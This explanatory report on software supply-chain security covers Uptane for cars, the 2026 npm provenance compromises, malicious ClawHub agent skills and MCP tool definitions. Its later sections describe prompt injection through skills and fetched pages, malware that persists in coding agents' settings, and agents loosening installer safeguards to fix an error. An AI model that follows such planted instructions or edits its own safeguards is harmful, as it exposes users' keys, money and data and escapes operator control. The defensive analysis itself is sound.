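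| Director's online keys, a supplier's keys, and the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys | Attacker can install any software on that supplier's ECUs | Attacker can install any software |

Recovery is also harder for ECUs that use partial verification. They don't process root files over the air, so the carmaker has no secure way to notify them that it has replaced a stolen key. After a break-in at the director, the deployment guidance recommends that owners take their cars to a dealer. Kuppusamy and colleagues advised full verification for every safety-critical ECU, but the standard leaves the choice to the carmaker.

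### The need for a trustworthy clock

As with TUF, an attacker can replay old metadata to an ECU whose clock is behind. An ECU whose clock is ahead rejects valid updates as expired. In the 2016 design, each ECU sends a random number to a time server, which signs it together with the current time so that an attacker can't reuse an earlier answer. The standard no longer requires this server, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane V.2.0.0* (2022), and carmakers can choose any secure time source. The deployment guidance advises against GPS because attackers often forge civilian signals.

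Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker without any keys can get around the expiry dates by blocking the messages that carry the time. The ECU's clock then stays at the last time it received, so the ECU again accepts old metadata that has since expired. The standard doesn't tell an ECU to stop when the time message is missing, and the deployment guidance gives conflicting instructions. Uptane's maintainers had not fixed this when the paper came out.

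This was one of eleven weaknesses that Lorch and colleagues identified, six of them new. They used automated tools to test eight security properties under nine sets of assumptions about the attacker. They modelled a car with one primary ECU and two secondary ECUs that perform partial verification, so some of the results don't apply to ECUs that perform full verification.

Hagen and colleagues used similar tools to verify UniSUF, a rival framework for cars, and concluded that it prevents cars from returning to obsolete software. But they assumed that every computer can read a universal clock and that an attacker can delay messages only for a limited time, so their model leaves out the attack that Lorch and colleagues found in Uptane.

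### What version reports reveal and what they can hide

Suppose the director orders version 13 for the brake ECU, but an attacker blocks it. The ECU's next report will still contain the hash of version 12. The director can't determine whether an attack or a loss of power caused the mismatch, but it can alert the carmaker. A rollback also shows up in the reports, for example when an ECU that used to report version 12 now reports version 11. In TUF, a client may detect a freeze, but it doesn't send the publisher a report of what it has installed.

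A hostile primary can't forge the brake ECU's report, because it doesn't have that ECU's key. If it leaves the report out, the director can detect the omission by checking its database.

The primary might instead send an old report. The director should reject any report whose number it has already seen, but Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker can intercept a report before it reaches the director and deliver it in a later cycle, when its number is still unused. The director then works from outdated information and may order the wrong software. The same attack works inside the car, because the primary signs the manifest without checking the secondaries' reports. Lorch and colleagues say that version 2.1 of the standard addressed both attacks.

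The standard recommends but does not require that the director check the signatures on the manifest. If a carmaker omits this check, an attacker outside the car can write the whole manifest.

Version reports offer little protection if the attacker controls the ECU that writes them. A compromised brake ECU can run malicious software and sign a report containing the hash of version 13. The signature is valid, but it shows only which key signed the report. The deployment guidance suggests looking for unusual patterns in past reports, but acknowledges that an attacker with an ECU's key can send fraudulent reports. It recommends repairing a compromised car by hand because, without trusted hardware such as a security chip, the carmaker can't easily be sure that a remote repair worked.

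Ordinary repairs can look like attacks. A replacement ECU has a new key, even if it is the same model, so the director may raise an alarm. The guidance recommends that authorized mechanics report the change to the carmaker separately. The carmaker could instead let the primary report the car's new configuration temporarily, which is quicker but makes a real attack easier to miss.

### What the standard covers

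The standard lists four goals an attacker may have, from least to most severe: reading updates, blocking them, making ECUs fail, and taking control of ECUs or the whole car. It assumes the attacker may be able to do any of the following:

- Intercept and change messages inside and outside the car.
- Take over either the director or the image repository, with the keys stored there, but not both.
- Take over either a primary or a secondary, but not both in the same car.

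The standard does not cover physical tampering with ECUs outside the car, attacks on the systems where suppliers build their software, or malware inside a package that the right people have signed. It also does not cover mirrors that replace a package with a malicious one that has the same version number. Kuppusamy and colleagues also excluded programming errors that might let an attacker take over an ECU. Uptane limits the harm a hostile ECU can do to other ECUs' updates, but other defences have to prevent the takeover.

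### Adoption and regulation

Hagen and colleagues describe Uptane as widely adopted and say that many in the industry consider it a de facto standard. The deployment guidance lists commercial versions from HERE Technologies and Airbiquity. Developers have been adding Uptane to Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by Toyota, Ford, Mercedes and others. But Lorch and colleagues reported in 2024 that this version left out core parts of the standard, including some metadata checks, and that they knew of no complete, freely available implementation. A carmaker's use of Uptane therefore doesn't guarantee that its cars run all the checks described here.

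UN Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021. In countries that apply it, a carmaker needs an audited system for managing software updates before it can get a new type of vehicle approved. The carmaker must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and ensure that a failed update leaves the car on its previous software version or in a safe state. Inspectors must be able to identify the approved software, and the carmaker must protect the identifiers or version numbers stored in the car against unauthorized changes. The regulation doesn't prescribe Uptane or any other protocol. A compromised ECU may report a false version number to an inspector, just as it may to Uptane's director.

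### Who decides what to install

In Uptane, each ECU checks its own updates, but the director chooses them and keeps a separate record of its choices. A compromised ECU can reject an update or sign a false report, but it can't change that record or sign new software for the other ECUs.

An agent that chooses its own skills and keeps the only record of what it has installed lacks this protection. Its operator could keep a separate list of approved versions, but would also need a way to find out what the agent is running without relying on the agent's own report. A later section describes a protocol that puts approval of an agent's successors outside the agent's control.

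## The 2026 npm compromises: malicious packages with valid provenance

TUF and Uptane deliver whatever authorized people have signed, but they don't protect the systems where publishers build their software. In spring 2026, attackers broke into one of these systems and published malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The packages passed provenance checks, a newer safeguard that traces each package to the build that produced it.

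### What provenance adds to a signature

Suppose the company behind the invoice skill keeps its source code in a public repository, and a build server turns it into the package that users install. The company's signature doesn't show whether the package was built from the public code or from a file an intruder put on the server. Provenance is a signed record that ties the package to a particular repository and build, so a client can refuse packages from anywhere else.

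in-toto, a framework from some of the researchers behind TUF, covers the whole path from source code to package. The company signs a layout, which lists the steps (say, review, build and package), the keys that may sign for each step, and the files that must pass unchanged from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. If someone adds a file between building and packaging, the hashes don't match and the client's check fails. An attacker who controls the build server can still sign a matching record for a tampered build. To guard against this, the layout can require two independent servers to produce the same output.

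Sigstore lets developers sign without looking after a long-lived key. npm uses it for packages that developers build on services such as GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code stored on GitHub. Signing takes five steps:

1. The build job gets a short-lived identity token from GitHub. The token identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the file of instructions the job follows.
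2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the key to the workflow.
4. The job signs the provenance record, and Rekor, an append-only public log, stores an entry for the signature.
5. The job discards the private key.

An attacker therefore has no long-lived key to steal, but one who takes the token while the job is running can get a certificate in the workflow's name. npm's "trusted publishing" relies on the same kind of token. Datadog Security Labs explains that a maintainer registers a repository and workflow with npm, which exchanges a matching token for short-lived permission to publish. An attacker inside the running job can therefore get both permission to publish and valid provenance.

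SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a client can rely on a build's provenance. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and signed provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent build steps from accessing signing keys. In its analysis of the May attacks, the SLSA project (2026) puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Several reports, including one from the SANS Internet Storm Center, wrongly put the malicious packages at Level 3.

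| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lockfile | The file matches the one whose hash someone recorded | Whether that file was safe |
| Signature with the publisher's key | Someone able to use the key signed the file | How they made the file |
| in-toto layout and records | Authorized keys signed an unbroken chain of steps | Whether an attacker controlled a machine in the chain |
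| Sigstore certificate and log entry | Someone with a valid token for the workflow signed the file | Whether the workflow's owner wanted the release |
| SLSA Level 2 provenance | The record came from a hosted build of the listed repository | Whether malicious code interfered with the build |
| SLSA Level 3 provenance | As for Level 2, and other builds could not interfere | Whether the source code is harmless |

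### TanStack: malware inside a genuine release job

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 of its packages. Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), the project's own account, describes three weaknesses and concludes that the attacker needed all three.

The attacker copied TanStack's repository, added malicious code to the copy, and opened a pull request proposing to merge the changes into the original. GitHub normally doesn't run jobs on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. But TanStack's job for measuring package sizes used a trigger called pull_request_target, which skips this approval and runs the job in the original repository's security context. The job built the attacker's code, and the build process ran it.

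The malicious code altered the job's cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse. TanStack had tried to limit the job to read-only access, but GitHub didn't apply that limit to the cache. GitHub saved the altered files under the name that TanStack's release job would look up. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request so that it appeared to change nothing, and closed it.

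Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered cache, and the malware took the identity token from the memory of the program running the job. It then published malicious versions directly to npm. The job's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. Another merge had started a second release job, and the malware published a second set of malicious versions six minutes after the first.

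An outside researcher reported the attack about 25 minutes later. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. npm generally doesn't let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so the maintainers had to ask npm's security staff to remove the files. As a result, people could still install them for hours longer.

The malware collected passwords and access keys from each computer that installed it, and tried to infect other packages that the victim maintained. The SLSA project counts more than 170 packages in the wider outbreak, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim, but investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no evidence that tampered code had reached Grafana's users.

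The provenance of the malicious versions listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. The record was accurate because the malware had signed from inside that workflow's job. The SLSA project concludes that a client checking for the expected repository and workflow would have accepted the packages.

However, the packages did not match TanStack's source code, because the malware had added a 2.3 MB program to each one. Anyone who rebuilt a package from the listed source on a separate system would have got a different file. This check works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes.

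### AntV: a stolen account and an unsupported figure

On 19 May an attacker published malicious versions of AntV, a set of charting libraries, and of other packages that the same npm account maintained. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub and npm, attributes the attack to a compromised maintainer account. Unlike the TanStack attacker, the AntV attacker didn't need to break into a build system.

Counts of the malicious versions differ slightly. OSV's *MAL-2026-4062* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists 631 versions of 314 packages, and SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* lists 637 versions of 317. OpenSourceMalware found 639 versions of 318 packages after discovering that npm's search index had missed some, and traced six more packages to a second stolen account. Microsoft reports that GitHub removed 640 malicious packages, a figure that probably counts each version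 separately. GitHub also cancelled 61,274 access tokens that allowed publishing without a second login check.

According to VentureBeat, 633 malicious versions passed provenance checks on 19 May. It gives no source for this number, and the accounts from Microsoft and SafeDep don't support it. Both describe malware that can produce valid provenance when it runs in a build job with an identity token. This ability could help the malware infect further packages, but it doesn't show that the versions published that day carried provenance. The attacker published those with a stolen npm token, which does not provide a build job's identity.

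According to SafeDep, the malware uses a stolen identity to get genuine Sigstore certificates. Although Microsoft calls this ability "provenance forgery", the malware doesn't break Sigstore's cryptography or invent a build job.

SafeDep found that the AntV malware closely matched the malware used three weeks earlier against packages from the software company SAP. The press calls this family Mini Shai-Hulud, a name also used for the TanStack outbreak. SafeDep also cites analyses of the malware's published source code, which other attackers could have reused, so the similarity doesn't prove that one attacker was responsible for all three attacks.

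### Hostile code in the source repository

In two later attacks, the malicious code was in the source repository. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add code to several repositories without review. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that the repositories' own build jobs then published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance.

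On 4 August an attacker compromised keyv, a data-storage library, in much the same way, through its maintainer's account. Cycode, a security company, puts the malicious commit at 09:02 UTC and the npm release at 09:35. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) confirms that the release had valid provenance and notes that provenance attests to the build, not the source.

A rebuild would not have exposed either attack, because the same source would have produced the same malware. A client could instead require proof of review through an in-toto layout or SLSA's newer Source Track, which records how each change entered the repository. This check fails if the attacker also controls the reviewers' accounts.

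### Defences and their costs

The table shows how each defence might have affected three of these attacks. The entries are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Defence | TanStack | AntV | keyv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds (SLSA Level 3) | Block the altered cache | No effect | No effect |
| Independent rebuild | Reveals the added program | Reveals the added program | Reproduces the malware |
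| Approval by one maintainer | Stops the release | Stops it unless the thief can also pass the login check | Stops it unless the thief can also pass the login check |
| Signatures from two of three release keys | Stop the release | Stop the release | Stop it if the signers inspect the code |
| One-day wait before installing | Works if npm removes the versions in time | Works if npm removes the versions in time | Works if npm removes the versions in time |
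| Monitoring the provenance log | Raises an alert within minutes | May find no entry | Raises an alert if someone notices an unplanned release |

npm began offering a form of human approval in May 2026. With staged publishing, as The Hacker News (2026) describes it, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer passes a two-factor login check and approves it. TanStack's malware could not have passed that check by itself. But someone has to be available for every release, and has to inspect the package, because its provenance may look perfect.

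VentureBeat recommends requiring two people to approve releases of any package with more than 10,000 weekly downloads. A project with one maintainer can't do this. Adding maintainers who can each publish alone makes it easier to steal an account that can publish. TanStack had seven maintainers, and Linsley counts them as seven separate targets. If two maintainers have to approve each release, stealing one account isn't enough to publish.

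Threshold release keys, like those for TUF's targets role, apply the same rule through signatures. The keyholders must keep their keys off the build server, replace lost ones, and be reachable for urgent repairs. Most developers may be unwilling to do this work, given how few PyPI projects in the *Diplomat* data signed their packages.

A client can enforce a waiting period without the publisher's help by refusing any version less than, say, seven days old, which gives researchers time to find malware. Without this delay, damage can occur quickly. VentureBeat reports that on 18 May an attacker published a malicious version of the code editor extension Nx Console that stayed available for less than 40 minutes. The developers' usage data showed about 6,000 activations, most of them through automatic updates, compared with 28 official downloads.

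Researchers can scan new releases for malware before anyone installs them, so delaying installation can help even if everyone does it and there are no early victims to warn the others. But an attacker can still get past the delay with malware that does nothing for eight days.

Waiting also delays fixes. If the invoice company publishes version 8 to fix a flaw that attackers are already using, a client with a seven-day wait stays exposed for a week, just as it would under a seven-day freeze attack. The client could make an exception for urgent fixes, but the operator's security staff or an independent vulnerability database would have to decide which releases qualify. If the publisher decided, a thief with the publisher's account would mark malware as urgent.

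Monitoring can shorten an attack but can't prevent it. Both TanStack release jobs failed even though malicious versions had appeared on npm. The SLSA project suggests an alert for that combination. Linsley considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Missing provenance can also be a warning sign. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* cites a separate attack on the library Axios, in which the malicious versions lacked the provenance that genuine releases normally had. A client that detected the change could have refused them.

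GitHub has closed some of the routes these attackers used. Since 26 June, jobs with untrusted triggers can read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. InfoQ (2026) reports that high-impact npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. The restriction gives the owner time to notice a theft, but it also delays a genuine maintainer who has lost a phone and needs to publish a fix.

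Attacks continued after these changes. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described a weakness in trusted publishing itself.

### Packages that coding agents install

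A coding agent that needs a charting library may choose and install a package without asking anyone. If the operator has listed the expected repository for that package, the installer can use provenance to reject a version built from a different one. But if the agent has just found an unfamiliar package, the installer has no expected repository to check against. Valid provenance then shows only that the package came from the repository the provenance names, and that repository may belong to an attacker.

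An agent can install a malicious version without choosing it. Many projects accept any later version within a range, and npm picks the highest one. SafeDep gives the example of echarts-for-react, an AntV-related package whose "latest" label still pointed to the safe version 3.0.6. A project that accepted 3.0.6 or any later 3.x version would have received the malicious 3.2.7 at its next clean install. A lockfile prevents this until someone updates it, and an agent trying to repair a failed installation might update it.

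A malicious package can also change the agent. SafeDep found that the AntV malware could add a start-up command to the settings of Claude Code and of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so that the malware ran again whenever a session began. Microsoft, however, found that the malware stopped immediately unless it was running on one of GitHub's Linux build servers. From there, it could still use stolen credentials to add the settings files to other repositories, and a developer who opened one of those repositories in Claude Code would run the malware. Deleting the original package would not remove the start-up command from the settings.

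Microsoft recommends pinning packages to known good versions and turning off their install scripts. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub's July 2026 list of its changes, includes turning these scripts off by default in version 12 of npm's installer. Malicious code elsewhere in a package can still run when the agent tests its work, so the operator should also keep passwords and publishing tokens out of the environment where the agent installs and runs packages.

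An agent that can edit its installer's settings can shorten the waiting period or turn the scripts back on. It might do this because it followed instructions on a malicious web page, or because the newest version would fix the error it is working on. The operator therefore has to keep these settings somewhere the agent can't write, and have someone other than the agent approve exceptions.

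## ClawHub: agents installing skills from strangers

In early 2026, attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, using accounts they had signed up for themselves. Unlike the npm attackers, they didn't have to take over a trusted project's release job or someone's account. A signature check would not have caught the skills, because no key had been stolen and no package had been altered.

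### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars, notes and messaging apps. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, says users typically also let it run terminal commands, read and write files, and use their keys for services such as GitHub and Google Workspace.

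ClawHub is OpenClaw's official marketplace. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), it opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills and had nearly 50,000 by April. At first, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there, with almost no security review.

Users and agents had little besides popularity by which to judge a skill. In March, researchers at the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count. They published a test skill that posed as an Outlook integration and pushed it to the top of the rankings. Tencent reports that OpenClaw agents choosing skills on their own also preferred the most downloaded ones, so an attacker who manipulated the ranking could reach agents whose users had never looked at the skill.

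### What the user approves and what the skill receives

When an agent runs a script from a skill's folder, the model normally receives only the output, so it may act on the result without having read the code.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users think they are approving and what the skill can do. The user approves the actions the skill declares, but installation gives the skill access to every action open to the agent. The invoice skill, for example, might declare only that it reads the files in one folder, while the agent can also send email and run any program. The approval also carries over to later sessions and to later versions of the skill's text.

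Authors can list the tools a skill needs in an optional field, but the Agent Skills standard doesn't require programs to enforce the list. Claude Code uses it when authorizing tool calls, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it, so a user who relies on the list may be protected in one program and not in another. Protection also depends on where the skill runs. On Anthropic's servers, it runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), but in Claude Code the same skill runs on the user's own computer, where isolation is optional.

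### Harm from instructions alone

A skill can harm its user without any malicious code, because the agent carries out written instructions with permissions it already has. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes money-radar, a skill that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list. The result looked like expert advice to the user, and the agent only fetched a file and wrote an answer, as it would for an honest financial skill.

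Another skill, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into a wallet that its operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell at a profit.

Database programs prevent a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so a customer's name can never run as a command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation. The model receives the publisher's instructions, and any web page the agent reads while following them, as ordinary text.

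A reviewer has to know what a skill is supposed to do to recognize a hostile instruction, and a short description rarely makes that clear. "Send a copy of each invoice to this address" could be a backup or a theft. Reviewers also have to read the description carefully, because the agent reads it at startup, and hostile text there can influence the agent even if it never uses the skill.

### The campaign of early 2026 and its counts

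The earliest malicious skill in Antiy CERT's timeline appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more. The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the attack the next day. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had been using an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed skills from ClawHub. With the agent's help, Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and validated every finding.

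The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. These were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and automatic updaters, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program. Their documentation listed a helper program as a prerequisite. On Macs, the helper was Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the other six skills, a weather tool, sent the agent's file of access keys to an outside address.

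Later reports gave different totals. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had identified 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, and Koi raised its own count to 824 on 16 February. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 skills that were likely malicious. These figures count different things:

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 listed at the time of the audit |
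| Antiy CERT, 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages uploaded by 12 accounts since ClawHub opened, including packages already removed |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Malicious skills found as the marketplace grew past 10,700 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 | Skills judged likely malicious among 2,556 |

Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that about 12% were malicious. A later count of 1,184 malicious packages includes deleted packages and ones uploaded after the audit, so dividing it by 2,857 would give a misleading 41%. The 1,184 packages came from very few accounts. One uploaded 677 of them and another 390.

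The damage is harder to establish. Tencent reports about 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency but gives no source for either figure. ClawHub's download counts can't confirm the number of installations, because Silverfort was able to inflate them easily.

### What screening caught and missed

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded by letting users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by three different users. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient. Reporting relies on users noticing the harm, and programs that steal passwords are designed to stay hidden.

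ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and ClawScan, which analyses a skill's code. It blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. Tencent also describes checks for signs of prompt injection, and a language model that assesses each skill's description, permissions and instructions.

Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same kind of false installation step as ClawHavoc to deliver password-stealing software for Macs. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and returned no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer and exploited a limit on what scanners examine. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. The other two were money-radar and letssendit.

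OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. These cases show that the screening had gaps, but not how many malicious skills it missed.

Tencent's April scan found another skill that had passed, disguised as a recovery tool for distributed computer systems. It downloaded and decoded data in a way that let an outside server run commands on the user's computer. Downloading and decoding are common in legitimate software, and 27,818 skills on ClawHub listed network access as a requirement. Tencent's scanner, which the company promotes in the same article, flagged the skill for the way it combined these steps.

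A skill can also become harmful after it has been scanned. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill through review at an open-source community repository and advertised it on Instagram. The skill sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, where they added hostile instructions after the review. Li and colleagues report that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents and that every scanner applied to the skill found nothing. Air Security also surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could change in this way.

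On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA to run NVIDIA's analysis tool on every skill and document what each one does. Reviewers could then check a skill's behaviour against its documentation.

Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from users' computers. A malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, was installed over 1.7 million times in July. The hosting platforms deleted it within twelve hours of being notified, but installed copies kept working and other sites still offered it. The Agent Skills standard has no way to tell a client that a skill has been revoked.

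### A formal model of the attacker

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, defines what an attacker can do and tries to prove limits on what a skill can access, whereas screening tools look for signs of known attacks. The definition adapts the Dolev–Yao model, used to study cryptographic protocols, in which the attacker controls the network but can't break the cryptography.

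In this version, the messages on the network are skill packages, each with a name, a version, contents and a list of declared capabilities. The attacker keeps a growing store of packages and may do six things:

- Intercept a package on its way to a client.
- Inject a package into a registry.
- Modify a package in transit.
- Drop a package so that it never arrives.
- Forge a new skill with any name, contents and declared capabilities.
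- Compromise a registry and change its entries.

An attacker can't sign with a key they don't hold, but they can sign a malicious skill with their own key. TUF doesn't cover this case because it doesn't check whether new software is trustworthy.

A capability pairs a resource with a level of access. There are eight resources, including files, the network and the command shell, and four levels, which from lowest to highest are none, read, write and admin. For each resource, an analysis program infers a level from the skill's contents and reports a violation if it is higher than the level the skill declares.

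Suppose the publisher declares that the invoice skill reads files and doesn't use the network. The program finds a command that sends data to a website, so I(network) is "write" while D(network) is "none", and the program reports a violation. If the publisher had declared write access to the network, the program would have reported no violation, even if the skill sent every invoice to a competitor.

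An operator can guard against this by setting a separate list of allowed capabilities. Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, can then choose compatible versions of skills and reject any that need more than the operator allows, whatever their publishers declare.

Bhardwaj proves three main results about attackers and access:

- The attacker is as powerful as any in the model. The proof matches every action another attacker might take with one of the six operations, so it doesn't cover actions outside that list.
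- If the analysis reports no violations, no run of the skill exceeds its declared capabilities. This holds only for operations that the program can extract from the skill's files. It excludes a web address that a script assembles while running, and anything the agent does because of how the model interprets the instructions.
- A correctly built sandbox would keep a skill within its declared capabilities while it runs. Bhardwaj specifies this sandbox but hasn't built it.

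The second result covers hidden access in code, then, but not the harm that money-radar did through instructions.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It detected 250 of the 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms. It missed all eight skills whose names collided with those of private packages, and four of the eight with lookalike names, because detecting these requires a list of other packages. Simple pattern matching would have caught the same 250 without the program's analysis of how data moves through a skill.

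These results may not carry over to ClawHub. Each malicious test skill used one known type of attack, but a real attacker can combine several or invent a new one. False alarms would probably also be more common, since many legitimate skills run programs and connect to the network.

### Seven categories of attack

Li and colleagues sort attacks on skills into seven categories with nineteen scenarios. They found documented incidents or demonstrations for every category except the last.

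| Category | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Gets a hostile skill to users through a lookalike name, a false ranking or a stolen account | The 29 skills named after ClawHub's own program |
| Consent abuse | Uses access that the user didn't realize they had granted | A demonstration skill that claimed to convert images but encrypted the user's files |
| Prompt injection | Puts hostile instructions in the skill or in text that it fetches | Air Security's documentation page |
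| Code execution | Runs harmful code through a script or a downloaded library | Two ClawHub skills with a backdoor inside a working search tool |
| Data exfiltration | Sends private data elsewhere | The weather tool that sent away access keys |
| Persistence | Changes the agent's memory or settings, so the harm outlasts the skill | A skill that adds a standing instruction to the agent's notes |
| Multi-agent propagation | Passes hostile instructions from one agent to others | An infected assistant that instructs an agent with more access |

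The changed notes remain after the skill is deleted, like the start-up command that the AntV malware could add. Operators can protect these files by making them read-only and requiring confirmation for any change.

Consent abuse is harder to fix. Li and colleagues propose tying each approval to the hash of one version, but the user would then have to approve every update. Someone with 20 skills that each update weekly would get 20 requests a week, and might soon accept them all without reading them. Li and colleagues say Android's early permission requests failed for this reason.

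As a compromise, they suggest asking again only when an update changes the skill's behaviour by more than a set amount. But they say no existing tool can reliably predict what a skill's instructions will make an agent do. Counting changed words is a poor substitute, because changing "ask before paying" to "pay" deletes two words and removes the user's control over payments. A hash also doesn't detect changes to outside pages, as in the Air Security case.

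### Which remedies would stop a hostile newcomer

A publisher could join ClawHub with a new name and a valid signing key, then upload a skill that is malicious from its first version. The table shows how five remedies would have affected three of the skills described above, as inferred from how each skill worked.

| Remedy | Weather tool that steals keys | ClawHavoc's false helper program | money-radar's paid recommendations |
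|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Verified publisher name | No effect unless it deters the publisher | Stops names that imitate a known publisher | No effect unless it deters the publisher |
| Approval tied to a version | No effect on the first version | No effect on the first version | No effect, and misses later changes to the list |
| Curated, signed catalogue | Stops it if reviewers find the theft | Stops it if reviewers investigate the helper | Stops it if reviewers object to the referral links |
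| Capability limits | Stop it if the skill can't read the key file | Stop the agent from installing the helper, but not the user | Little effect |

The newcomer's signature would be genuine. As Li and colleagues point out, a signature verifies authorship but not intent.

Verifying publishers' identities would make lookalike names harder to use and might deter people who don't want to be traced. It could also stop one person from posing as several publishers. Tencent found three accounts with nearly identical names that had published 551 skills between them and seemed to share one production process. But a newcomer can still pass an identity check and then publish malware, and someone who takes over a verified account inherits its reputation.

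Of these remedies, only a curated catalogue has someone other than the publisher judge the skill before users can install it. Li and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Verified Agent Skills, whose operators scan and sign skills before distributing them. The signature records that a skill went through this process. If an agent can install only from the catalogue, it can't install the newcomer's skill until that skill passes.

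How much this protects users depends on the review. Air Security's skill passed a review, and a catalogue that relied on the screening ClawHub used in May might have signed all five skills that Unit 42 found. Li and colleagues advise operators to state exactly what a review establishes, because users may take "scanned" to mean "safe". Reviewers should also either reject skills that take instructions from outside pages or require the package to include a fixed copy of each page.

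Careful review takes time, and ClawHub gained tens of thousands of skills in a few months. A catalogue with thorough review of every skill would be much smaller, and its updates, including security fixes, would come out later. NVIDIA's catalogue is also optional, so it does not protect an agent that can still install skills from elsewhere.

Capability limits work even when reviewers miss a malicious skill. A weather skill needs to contact a weather service but has no reason to read the agent's access keys. If the agent's software enforced that limit, the malicious weather skill could not steal the keys. The operator has to set the limit, because a hostile publisher would declare whatever access the attack required.

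OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, offered from 2023 to 2024, had tighter limits than skills. Each plugin could perform only the operations in its published list, its code ran on the provider's servers, and reviewers checked it before release. But developers had to write a technical specification for every plugin, and plugins couldn't describe complicated procedures. Few people used them, and OpenAI shut them down. Skills are easier to write because their instructions can cover almost anything, but this also makes it harder to list in advance what each skill should be able to do.

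ClawHavoc exposes another weakness of capability limits, because a sandbox around the agent doesn't restrict what the user does outside it. ClawHavoc's documentation often included instructions for the user, rather than the agent, to paste a command into a terminal. The operator could block unapproved programs on the whole computer, but many people who run a personal agent at home are their own operators and can override the block.

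Money-radar's web access was reasonable, since a financial adviser needs current information. An operator could allow only independent sources and block the publisher's list, but someone would first have to notice that the publisher profited from the advice.

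## MCP servers: tools that change after approval, and signed tools that leak

An operator can copy a skill's folder, hash it and read it. An MCP server is a running program, often on someone else's computer, and its owner can change a tool without the user installing anything new.

### How an agent learns about a tool

Suppose the invoice company offers an MCP server as well as a skill. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's client sends the server a "tools/list" request to get its tools. The server might return a tool named "read_invoice", with the description "Reads an invoice and returns the total" and a schema that specifies a file name as input. The client passes this definition to the model. When the model calls the tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which runs whatever code it currently has under that name.

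A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and notes on the tool's behaviour, but the specification lists no field for a version number, hash or signature. If the company, or someone who has broken into its server, adds a sentence to the description telling the agent to send the user's contact list with each invoice, the model receives that sentence the next time the client fetches the tool list.

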